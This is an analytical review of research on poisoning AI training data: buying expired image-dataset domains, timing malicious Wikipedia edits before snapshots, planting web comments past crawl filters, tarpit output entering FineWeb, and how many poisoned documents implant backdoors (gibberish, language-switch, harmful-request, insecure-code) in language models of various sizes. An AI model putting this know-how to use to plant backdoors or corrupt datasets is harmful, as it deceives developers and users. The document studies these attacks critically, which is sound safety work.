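In the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the server ran for six months from August 2022, and that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in that time. In the revised version, they wrote that it ran for twelve months but kept the sentence about 800 downloads, including the words "over the six months".

Most likely the server kept running after the first version appeared and nobody updated the total. The first version's table fits this explanation. Its monthly minimums for the ten datasets add up to 115 downloads, or at least 1,380 a year, so 800 is too low for twelve months. Over six months the minimums add up to 690, so a true total somewhat above 800 is plausible. The figure is therefore best read as more than 800 downloads in six months across all ten datasets.

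In *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the summary of a talk, Carlini wrote that he could have poisoned the training data of anyone who had used LAION-400M in the previous six months. This is true only of people who downloaded the images during those months, not of people who used an older copy. At ten or more full downloads a month, there would have been at least 60 such downloads.

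### The precautions, and what intrusion remained

The server returned "404 Not Found" for every image, the usual reply when a file doesn't exist. The team checked that the standard downloading tools skip an image when they receive this reply. The downloader would also have gone without the image if the researchers had not bought the domain, because there would have been no server.

The home page of each domain carried a notice that explained the study, gave an email address and offered to return the domain to any previous owner who had let it lapse by mistake, but nobody got in touch. The researchers limited their lookups to 500 a second and asked for the prices of only the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. The ethics board of ETH Zurich, where two of them worked, classed the study as "exempt", a category for research that doesn't need the board's full review. Google has no such board,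 but its specialists in ethics, law, privacy and security reviewed the plan.

The people whose requests the server logged had not agreed to take part, and the team could hardly have asked them beforehand, because it didn't know who they were. In the notice on the home page, the team promised to delete the logs at the end of the study, and sooner for anyone who asked. But a downloading program fetches the image files without opening the home page, so the people being studied were the least likely to see the notice.

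How serious this is depends on what the logs could reveal. Most website owners keep similar records, and the researchers published only totals and charts. Still, a log like this could show that a certain company was collecting a dataset of faces. Hashing the IP addresses gives limited protection. The older type of address, which most of the internet still uses, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone who obtained the logs could hash them all and look for matches, unless the team had mixed a secret value into the calculation, which Carlini and colleagues don't mention doing.

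The study also had a small protective effect while it ran, since nobody else could use the domains the researchers held. The notice said that the team would let the domains expire again after the study, and then anyone could buy them.

### Looking for attacks that had already happened

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already bought domains to poison the dataset. They looked for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset's release. Either change alone is weak evidence, because companies often sell domains and website owners often resize images.

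The researchers had the original images for CC-3M and examined every domain that hosted more than ten of them. When they compared how similar the old and new images looked, only one domain showed both signs. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. When they checked instead whether the files were identical, they found two more domains. Both registrations had lapsed, but the owners hadn't changed, and the images had only been saved in a different format.

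Nobody had kept the original LAION-400M images, so the team compared the images' old and new CLIP embeddings. It counted an image as modified if the similarity between the two was below 0.99, where 1 means identical. By this measure, 183 million images had been modified by August 2022, and 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one modified image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified images. Some were for sale, many still belonged to their original owners, and none looked malicious.

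An attacker who had replaced a great many images on one domain would probably have been among those 700, but smaller attacks could easily have gone undetected. If the researchers picked 3,000 of the domains at random and found no attack, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one domain in 1,000 was malicious, which still allows for up to about 4,200 malicious domains.

The search also relied on a change of owner, so it would miss an attacker who broke into a website or had owned it from the start. It would also miss an attacker who restored the original pictures before the team looked or, in CC-3M, one who used a domain with ten images or fewer. The team searched only two of the ten datasets.

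A later study, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), searched CC-3M by image content, which doesn't depend on who owns the domain. The researchers trained a CLIP model on the dataset and ranked the images by how far their embeddings lay from those of their neighbours. In tests with deliberately planted backdoors, poisoned images usually ranked near the top.

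At the top of the list for the ordinary dataset, the researchers found placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. They also found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which made up about 0.03% of the dataset. They suspect that models trained on the data have learned the cake as an accidental backdoor, though nothing suggests that anyone planted it. Some of the backdoors they planted themselves worked with only 0.01%. A search for changes of ownership could not have found the cake pictures.

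### Domain expiry since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 count of expired and buyable domains, and some of the datasets are no longer available in the same form. 404 Media reported that LAION took down LAION-400M at the same time as LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) gives the size of Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B, as about 5.5 billion entries, down from 5.85 billion. Most of the old domains are therefore probably still on the list.

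The closest thing to a new measurement is a by-product of a project that wrote new captions for existing images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) includes download statistics for DataComp, another large list of captioned image addresses. By 3 April 2026, the project had tried 372 million of the 941 million addresses on its list. It downloaded 76.1% of those it tried, and 2.9% failed because the domain name was unknown.

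This is almost twice the highest share that Carlini and colleagues found for any of the large captioned datasets in 2022, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the lists are different and a downloader's error log can include temporary faults that four lookups over three months would have ruled out. The project also had no reason to check whether the domains were for sale. Its figures do show that treating every dead link as an opening for an attacker would be misleading. Nearly a quarter of the addresses failed, but only about one failure in eight involved an unknown domain. In many of the other cases, the server still responded but refused the request or no longer had the file.

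A link's age may not help much in predicting whether it still works. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of DataComp's image pool, compared when the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, first recorded working and failed links. The dates were roughly similar for both groups. However, the archive had records for only 21.3% of the failed links in the sample, and the audit did not separate expired domains from deleted images.

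Counting failures also misses domains that somebody new has already bought, because these respond normally. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) measured a similar problem in web pages cited as evidence for answers to experts' questions. Judged by the server's reply alone, 11.8% of the pages were dead. The share rose to 16.0% when the researchers included pages that loaded but showed an error message, substitute content or the filler that speculators put on unused domains. The 2022 count has the same gap, because it included only domains that were still available to buy.

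## How can tampering with Wikipedia and web crawls be studied without tampering?

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article or comment on a blog without buying a domain. But an editor may undo the change before anyone copies the page, or a developer's filters may discard the page afterwards. Researchers have estimated how likely each outcome is by using material that was already public, such as Wikipedia's edit history and archived web pages.

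### How often would a bad edit reach a snapshot?

Wikipedia forbids automated copying of its live site, so developers train on its snapshots instead. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know how much of a snapshot an attacker could alter through frontrunning. They considered test edits unethical, so they used the public record of all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how quickly editors undo each other's changes.

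The record doesn't mark edits as malicious, so the researchers looked for edits that were later undone. Editors usually leave a short comment with each edit, and when they undo one they often write "revert" or an abbreviation of it. The researchers searched the comments for a fixed list of such words, assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. On English Wikipedia, about 35% of reversions came more than 30 minutes after the edit, and about 32% more than an hour after.

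The researchers then imagined one malicious edit to every article. Such an edit reaches the snapshot only if the attacker makes it before Wikipedia copies the article and no editor undoes it before then. The researchers knew the time of copying only to within a window, so they assumed the worst for the attacker and counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the window began and lasted until the window ended.

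In words, the estimate is the average, over all articles, of

(1 if the edit comes before the window, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody undoes it before the window closes)

In symbols, let n be the number of articles, eᵢ the time of the edit to article i, and sᵢ and fᵢ the start and end of its window. R(x) is the share of reversions that happen within a time x of the edit. Then

share in snapshot ≥ (1/n) × Σ 1[eᵢ ≤ sᵢ] × (1 − R(fᵢ − eᵢ))

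where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose an attacker edits three articles at noon, about a lighthouse, a canal and a beetle:

- Wikipedia copies the lighthouse article between 12:10 and 12:40. The edit is in time and has to last 40 minutes. If 34% of edits last that long, the article contributes 0.34.
- It copies the canal article between 14:00 and 15:00, so the edit has to last three hours. If 25% do, the article contributes 0.25.
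- It copies the beetle article between 11:50 and 12:20. The edit may have been in time, but it may also have been too late, so the article contributes 0.

The estimate is (0.34 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 20%. The same calculation for the real English Wikipedia gave 6.5%.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the English analysis for 35 other languages. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 were higher than the English figure. Some of the lowest results are weak evidence of safety, because small Wikipedias with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, have wide windows, and assuming the worst for the attacker then produces a very low number. The researchers also weren't active contributors to any of these Wikipedias, so they had to infer from samples of comments which words signal a reversion. The results still matter because multilingual training sets tend to rely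 on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do.

### Which assumptions raise the estimate and which lower it?

The 6.5% is a success rate per edit. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so an attacker who wanted to alter 6.5% of them in the snapshot, about 400,000, would have to edit every article. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on editing speed would probably prevent this. An attacker who made only 100 edits would, by this estimate, get six or seven into the snapshot.

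| What the calculation assumes | Why this may be wrong | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia copies each article at the worst moment for the attacker | The real moment is usually kinder | Too low |
| Each reversion undoes the edit just before it | The bad edit may be older | Too low |
| The list of words finds typical reversions | It often finds automated ones, which tend to be fast | Too low |
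| Somebody undoes every bad edit eventually | Edits that nobody noticed leave no reversion to count | Too low |
| The attacker tries each article once | An attacker could try again | Too low |
| Wikipedia doesn't limit or ban the attacker | It does both | Too high |
| The attacker knows the best timing | The researchers chose it with hindsight, from the same data | Slightly too high |
| Past reversions show how editors would treat an attack | A careful attacker is not an ordinary vandal | Unclear |

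The last assumption is the hardest to check. The record mixes crude vandalism with honest edits that another editor disliked, and neither closely resembles a plausible false date in an obscure biography. A subtle falsehood could last much longer than a swear word, but thousands of similar falsehoods on the same day might alert editors. Some researchers have inserted false claims into Wikipedia to measure how long they last, which raises ethical problems.

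Carlini and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and for a single edit it probably is. But it is not a lower bound on what an attacker could do to Wikipedia as a whole, because that depends mostly on limits and bans the calculation leaves out. The estimate also applies to the 2022 snapshots, and the researchers proposed changes to the snapshot process that would lower it.

### From 6.5% of Wikipedia to 0.27% of a training set

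Souly and colleagues restate the estimate as about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens for training language models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) show the calculation in an earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They multiplied 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of the training data, which they gave as 4.3%.

That share is almost certainly a mistake. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, list 4.3 *billion* tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. This is 0.14%. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, who trained a family of open models on Dolma, split the text into tokens differently and counted 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, which is also 0.14%. With this share, the result is about a thirtieth of the published one:

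6.5% × 0.14% ≈ 0.009%

The error affects Zhang, Rando and colleagues' argument that their experiments are realistic. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data in most of them and cited the 0.27% figure as evidence that an attacker could do the same. At the corrected figure of 0.009%, Wikipedia alone would supply less than a tenth of the poisoned data those experiments used. However, their gibberish backdoor also worked when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data, which is below the corrected figure.

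The conversion's second problem is that it treats a share of articles as a share of tokens. Carlini and colleagues estimated the share of articles into which an attacker could get an edit. In both later papers, the figure becomes 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, and poisoning that many would require the attacker to replace the entire text of each article. An editor would probably notice that sooner than a changed sentence. If each edit altered a twentieth of an article, the poisoned share of Dolma would be less than 0.0005%.

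Wikipedia's share also varies between collections and between stages of training. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3 Mix, a newer version of the collection. But developers often give it more weight in mid-training, a shorter stage towards the end of pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up between 3.6% and 7.1% of the mid-training mixes for the OLMo 2 models. Multiplying those shares by 6.5% gives 0.23% to 0.46%, so the published 0.27% happens to be about right for that stage, if one ignores the problem with tokens.

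Souly and colleagues found that the success of backdoor attacks depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not on their share of the data. But their 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, most of them gibberish, so 250 articles with one altered sentence each would contain much less poisoned text.

### Planting comments in stored copies of web pages

Graf and colleagues asked a similar question about public comment sections. They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of comments. In the stored copies of pages that had them, they replaced real comments with planted ones, each a question and answer of about 37 words, and left the websites themselves unchanged. They then ran the altered copies through publicly released software for Dolma 3 that extracts the plain text from each page and keeps or discards it.

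| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page shows comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives the extraction of plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the altered pages. As a control, the team ran the same pages with their original comments, and 7.2% passed, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. The filters therefore rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the planted comment, for example because the page wasn't in English. The team also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly raise the pass rate. Both results suggest that whether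 a page passes depends on its overall content and that one comment has little effect.

Replacing text in a stored page doesn't test whether someone could have posted it there. To check that step, the team posted comments to its private WordPress sites. The choice of WordPress mattered because it runs on 85.2% of the pages with comments. The sites accepted anonymous comments with their default settings, and the comments then appeared in the extracted text.

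In their study of advertisements, the researchers first examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. They found no text advertisements, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. They then visited 10,000 of the pages on the live web with an automated browser, so that the advertisements would appear. Only 5.6% of the slots contained text in the page itself, and advertisers had written none of it. This is strong evidence that advertisements are a poor way to poison text datasets, and the researchers obtained it by only reading pages, without buying any advertisements.

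The evidence that comments are a good route is weaker, mainly because the 3.4% counts pages that *show* comments, and an attacker needs pages that *accept* them. Graf and colleagues separately examined 372,883 pages with comments and found that only 84,429, or about 23%, let people post without an account. If the same proportion applies to the smaller sample, and the attacker never opens an account, the overall probability falls from 0.13% to about 0.03%. An attacker who wanted 250 comments to reach the dataset would then have to post more than 800,000, compared with about 190,000 at the original rate. Moderators and spam filters would raise the number further, but researchers can't detect them from a stored page, which Graf and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

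Repetition might also reduce the attacker's chances. The team checked for duplicate pages, which made no difference. But *SwaFlow* mentions that the standard recipe for Dolma 3 also removes repeated passages within pages, which affects 14.3% of the web documents. Someone who posted the same comment on thousands of pages would probably do worse than estimated.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The first figure is a share of all crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, while the second is a share of the finished collection, so the two are not directly comparable. As a share of the finished collection, the comments would make up more than 0.13%. But the comment estimate would require a planted comment on every page that shows comments, just as the Wikipedia estimate would require an edit to every article.

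### Tracing bad text that other people have published

Researchers can also look for unwanted material that somebody else has already put online. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One of these tools, Poison Fountain, produces ordinary text as well as the faulty code that its backers ask website owners to feed to crawlers. Others were "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. The best-known tarpit, Nepenthes, generates text that sounds normal for a few words at a time but makes no sense overall.

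The team searched Reddit for public addresses where such tools were running and kept eight. It then looked them up in Common Crawl's archive and read the stored pages, because an address can appear in the archive without any of the tool's output. For the first six months of 2026, the team found 564 different documents from three of the addresses. Nepenthes accounted for 495, a blogger's home-made tarpit for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. The archive held no tool output from the other five addresses. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another had never been archived.

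An archived page still has to get through a developer's filters. The researchers rebuilt the filters of three public text collections that draw on Common Crawl and tested several kinds of material:

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages from the archive | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
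| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the filters more often than ordinary pages did in two of the three collections, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. The differences between collections are more informative. The same text was about 500 times as likely to get into C4 as into DCLM-baseline, so an estimate based on one set of filters, like that of Graf and colleagues, may be far off for a developer who uses another.

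The filters also don't seem to test for whether a text is true. Three people checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of them. Most of the rejected text failed a rule about the share of words that contain letters, and genuine documentation failed that rule even more often. For code, the researchers rebuilt the filters behind the training data of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing language models. These filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code. Among the code samples checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. However, StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the faulty code to one.

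Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared one of their filter estimates with a real outcome. FineWeb is a finished collection that anyone can search, and it includes crawls from early 2025, when the tarpit Nepenthes was already running. The team searched two of those crawls, which contained 36 archived Nepenthes pages, and found one of the pages in FineWeb. Its timestamp matched the archive's to the second. The rebuilt filters kept 3.0% of such pages, so the expected number was also about one. This is weak support for the 3.0% estimate, because one page in 36 is compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 14%. But it shows that a tarpit's output has passed through real crawling and filtering into a published training set.

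The study added very little to the harm the tools might do. The researchers limited how often they requested pages, ran the large crawl tests on their own copy of a tarpit and put none of the output online. An ethics board approved the work. They didn't train a model on the material, so they have no evidence of how it would affect one.

### What public records leave out

The search for tool output could only find addresses that somebody had disclosed. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, so researchers can't search an archive for its wording. If a shop owner passes that text to crawlers through the shop's own website without disclosing it, the result looks like any other page in the archive. The team found output at three addresses, all run by the developers of the three tools, so the 564 documents are a minimum and provide little evidence of how much other website owners have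 contributed.

A larger gap is the lack of data on commercial crawlers. AI companies rarely publish what they collect or how they filter it, so all of these studies use Common Crawl and public filters as substitutes. A company with stricter filters might keep none of this material, and one that crawls sites more often than Common Crawl might collect far more of it.

Public records are good evidence of whether a kind of text can get into training data. A single page in FineWeb is enough to show that tarpit text can, and the absence of text advertisements from a million advertising slots suggests that advertisements can't, at least with crawlers that work like Common Crawl's. The records are much weaker evidence of how much text an attacker could insert, because people respond to attacks. In the estimates for Wikipedia and comment sections, an attacker's ten-thousandth attempt is as likely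 to succeed as the first, although editors and moderators would probably have noticed by then.

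## Do results from small experiments hold for large training runs?

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, so published poisoning experiments use much smaller models. Their results would hold at full size if the differences between small and large runs, such as the number of parameters and the amount of clean text, don't affect the outcome, or affect it in a regular way that researchers have measured.

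### Early results depended on the set-up

Early research on poisoning neural networks dealt mostly with image classifiers, and researchers often tested an attack on one kind of network with one training recipe. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues reproduced the original tests of four such attacks as closely as they could, then changed one component at a time.

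The attacks usually became weaker as the tests came closer to ordinary practice. Two had worked on models trained without data augmentation, the routine step of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. With augmentation, their success rates fell to 51% and 19%. Another attack's success rate dropped to 18% when it was tested on a more common network design than the original one.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned the usual measure of an attacker's budget, the percentage of the data that is poisoned. One percent is five images in a 500-image dataset and 500 images in a 50,000-image dataset. When they kept the share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates varied with no consistent pattern. Which of two attacks looked stronger even depended on the size of the dataset.

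### 250 documents at four model sizes

Researchers who poisoned pretraining data continued to measure the poison as a percentage of the dataset. For example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data in most of their experiments. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues later used. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, they would have to insert more documents as datasets grew, which would make the largest models harder to poison.

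Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that gives roughly the best performance for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

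The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data this becomes in larger runs, and how many poisoned documents an attacker would need if the share had to stay the same.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for a constant 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
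| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The last column turned out not to apply, since 250 documents were enough at every size and 100 were too few. The models also began to produce gibberish after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

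The experiment is less precise about *how* constant the number is, because it included only three doses. The smallest model might need 110 documents and the largest 240, and the results would look much the same. Suppose the requirement grows as a power k of the dataset's size. It can have grown at most 2.5-fold, from 100 to 250, while the data grew almost 22-fold, so

k ≤ ln 2.5 ÷ ln 21.7 ≈ 0.3

At this upper limit, the number of poisoned documents needed would rise from 250 to about 840 for a model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same ratio of tokens to parameters. This extrapolation is rough, but 840 is far below the more than 300,000 documents that would be needed if poisoned documents had to make up a constant share of the training data.

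### What cheaper substitutes reproduce

Training 72 models from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their other experiments on existing models. The Pythia models, an open family made for research, come with copies saved at many points in their training (checkpoints), including the internal records of the program that adjusts the parameters. The researchers loaded the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about halfway through its 143,000 training steps and continued training it with some poisoned data. A run of 300 steps is around 0.2% of the full training, so they could afford to try many variations.

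This time the planted behaviour was the switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each on a few batches containing only poisoned examples. (A batch is the group of examples processed before each update of the model's parameters.) All three learned the backdoor within four batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

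Resumed training very closely reproduces the conditions at one moment of a real run, but the poison arrives in a short burst, at a rate at least 600 times higher than in the 13-billion-parameter run with 250 documents. Denser batches also required more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Four Pythia batches hold 4,096 examples but produce only four updates, whereas 250 scattered documents can influence nearly 250 updates. The resumed runs therefore support the general rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the rate, but not the specific figure of 250.

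Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a small dataset, takes even less compute. Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor for harmful requests in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to plant the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

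The commercial service gives outsiders access to a model they could never train themselves, but it doesn't show them how the training works. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the harmful-request backdoor, and the researchers couldn't determine why. One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. When they lowered that setting from 16 to 1 in the language-switch experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold had a much smaller effect.

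The provider can also stop an experiment. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) omits some results because OpenAI's moderation system had disabled the fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning also lacks most of the features that distinguish pretraining. In fine-tuning, the model is already fluent, the examples all look alike, and the attacker needs access to data that developers usually select more carefully than web pages.

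Souly and colleagues had a program search for simple formulas that fit their results. For Llama, it produced

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To reach 80%, this formula requires about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives 32 and 37, although the real models needed between 50 and 90. The researchers warn that small changes to the data can produce different equations, so these formulas are a poor basis for predictions about larger datasets.

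Researchers can also save money by fitting several experiments into one training run, as Carlini and colleagues did with their 20 image attacks. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) applies this to pretraining, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. At least seven experiments shared the run, including a repeat of earlier poisoning work. The paper reports that 0.01% of the data is enough for the gibberish attack. That is 21 million tokens, or 12,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, so the experiment doesn't test whether 250 documents would be enough. Researchers who combine experiments also have to check that the experiments don't influence one another.

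### Are larger models easier to poison?

In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, model size and dataset size grew together, so two opposite effects may have cancelled out. More clean text could dilute the poison, while a larger model could learn more from each poisoned document. Bowen and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by fine-tuning 24 open models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples each. Between 0 and 100 of the examples were poisoned.

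The researchers planted three kinds of behaviour: harmful answers, political bias, and a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. They scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after training and measured how the increase in score changed with the logarithm of model size. The coefficient was 0.063 for harmful answers (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). The first two results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the third could be. If the logarithm is natural, the score for harmful answers rose by about 0.15 more in a model ten times larger.

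One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training may have made the larger versions robust, or that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend after full training is statistically significant for all three behaviours, but the researchers chose to exclude it after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. The lowest nonzero poisoning rate they tested was 0.5%, thousands of times the share of poisoned data in the training set of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

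Other evidence is mixed but leans the same way. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in a second experiment from the same paper, which aimed to lower performance in general.

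If larger models do learn backdoors more easily, a failed attack on a small model is weak evidence that a large one is safe. The number of poisoned documents needed may then stay constant only when models and datasets grow together. Training a small model on an enormous amount of text would dilute the poisoned documents without making the model any better at learning from them. Souly and colleagues checked this at two model sizes, but only between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter.

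### When the share still matters

Clean text may do so little to weaken a backdoor because it doesn't contradict the poisoned examples. If the trigger never appears in the clean text, none of that text teaches the model to respond normally to it.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied this in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two groups. They asked how strong a trigger has to be when only a small share π of the data is poisoned. A trigger of strength α might be, say, a sticker of a certain brightness. If the neuron can only weigh features that were fixed in advance, the required strength follows

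α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If it can also learn a new feature, as modern networks do, the requirement is milder:

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be ten times stronger in the first case but only about 3.2 times stronger in the second. Feature learning also allowed weaker triggers in experiments with small image datasets.

The theory fits the results of Souly and colleagues only loosely. The poisoned share of the training data fell 22-fold between their smallest and largest models, so by the second formula the trigger would need to be about 2.2 times as strong. But they used the same trigger throughout, and it kept working. The trigger may have been stronger than necessary from the start, or a single neuron may be too simple to represent a language model.

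False facts differ from backdoors because clean text often contradicts them. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested models after continued pretraining on text with different shares of falsehoods. At 90% and 100%, the models came to prefer the wrong answer on most questions. At 50% the change came later and was only partial, and at 10% the models changed little. These shares are far larger than in any realistic attack, but the results suggest that the effect of a false claim depends on how often the model also sees the true version. The constant share that Alber and colleagues assumed in their estimate for Llama 2 is therefore more reasonable for medical claims than it would be for a backdoor.

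The share also matters when poison lowers a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained small language models at various poisoning rates and compared each with a clean model of the same design and training length. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε:

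Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and a changed with model size and length of training, so a curve from a small model can't be applied directly to a large one. At a matched point in training, both were higher for larger models. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 3 and a = 1.2. At a poisoning rate of 1%, perplexity rises by 1.0% in the small model and 1.2% in the large one. At 0.1%, it rises more in the small model, by 0.1% compared with 0.075% in the large one. Small experiments often test only high rates, so they could lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about which model is more vulnerable to a realistic attack.

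### Clean data can make poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case in which clean data strengthened poison, whereas most of this research treats clean data as weakening poison or leaving it unchanged. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular name. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists. The lists contained no German words, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German.

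The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts without the name. The model now answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared in a question and never when it didn't. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no such effect, so the extra training wasn't the cause.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the 5,000 lists leave it unclear whether German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. The clean lists settle the question, because they contain the same task without the name. In their simplified model, the fraction of the behaviour that gets through is

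L = 1 ÷ [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q is the similarity between the two kinds (from 0 to 1), and a and c are constants that describe how strongly the model resists change. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, L rises to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 250 poisoned examples, it is 0.14, so an attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison.

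A small experiment that tests poison in isolation could therefore make harmful poison look harmless. Nobody knows how often this would happen in pretraining, because Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier. The effect also disappeared when they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, and most web text has even less in common with any particular poison.

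### From gibberish to a frontier model

The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments on one simple behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger. This requires no skill, and a model either does it or doesn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

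Later results suggest that findings from small experiments often hold for large training runs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found no trace of a planted command at any of three model sizes when the pretraining data included 250 poisoned documents. However, the researchers measured this after post-training, which may have removed a backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can also vary for the same model. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes attempts to make Qwen3-8B call on an "oracle" instead of answering questions directly. The attack began to work at 40 to 45 poisoned examples with a trigger, but took about 3,000 to reach a similar level without one, perhaps because the poison had to overcome the model's usual habit on every question. In a comparison between models, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 9 poisoned examples and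 Qwen3-8B needed 30.

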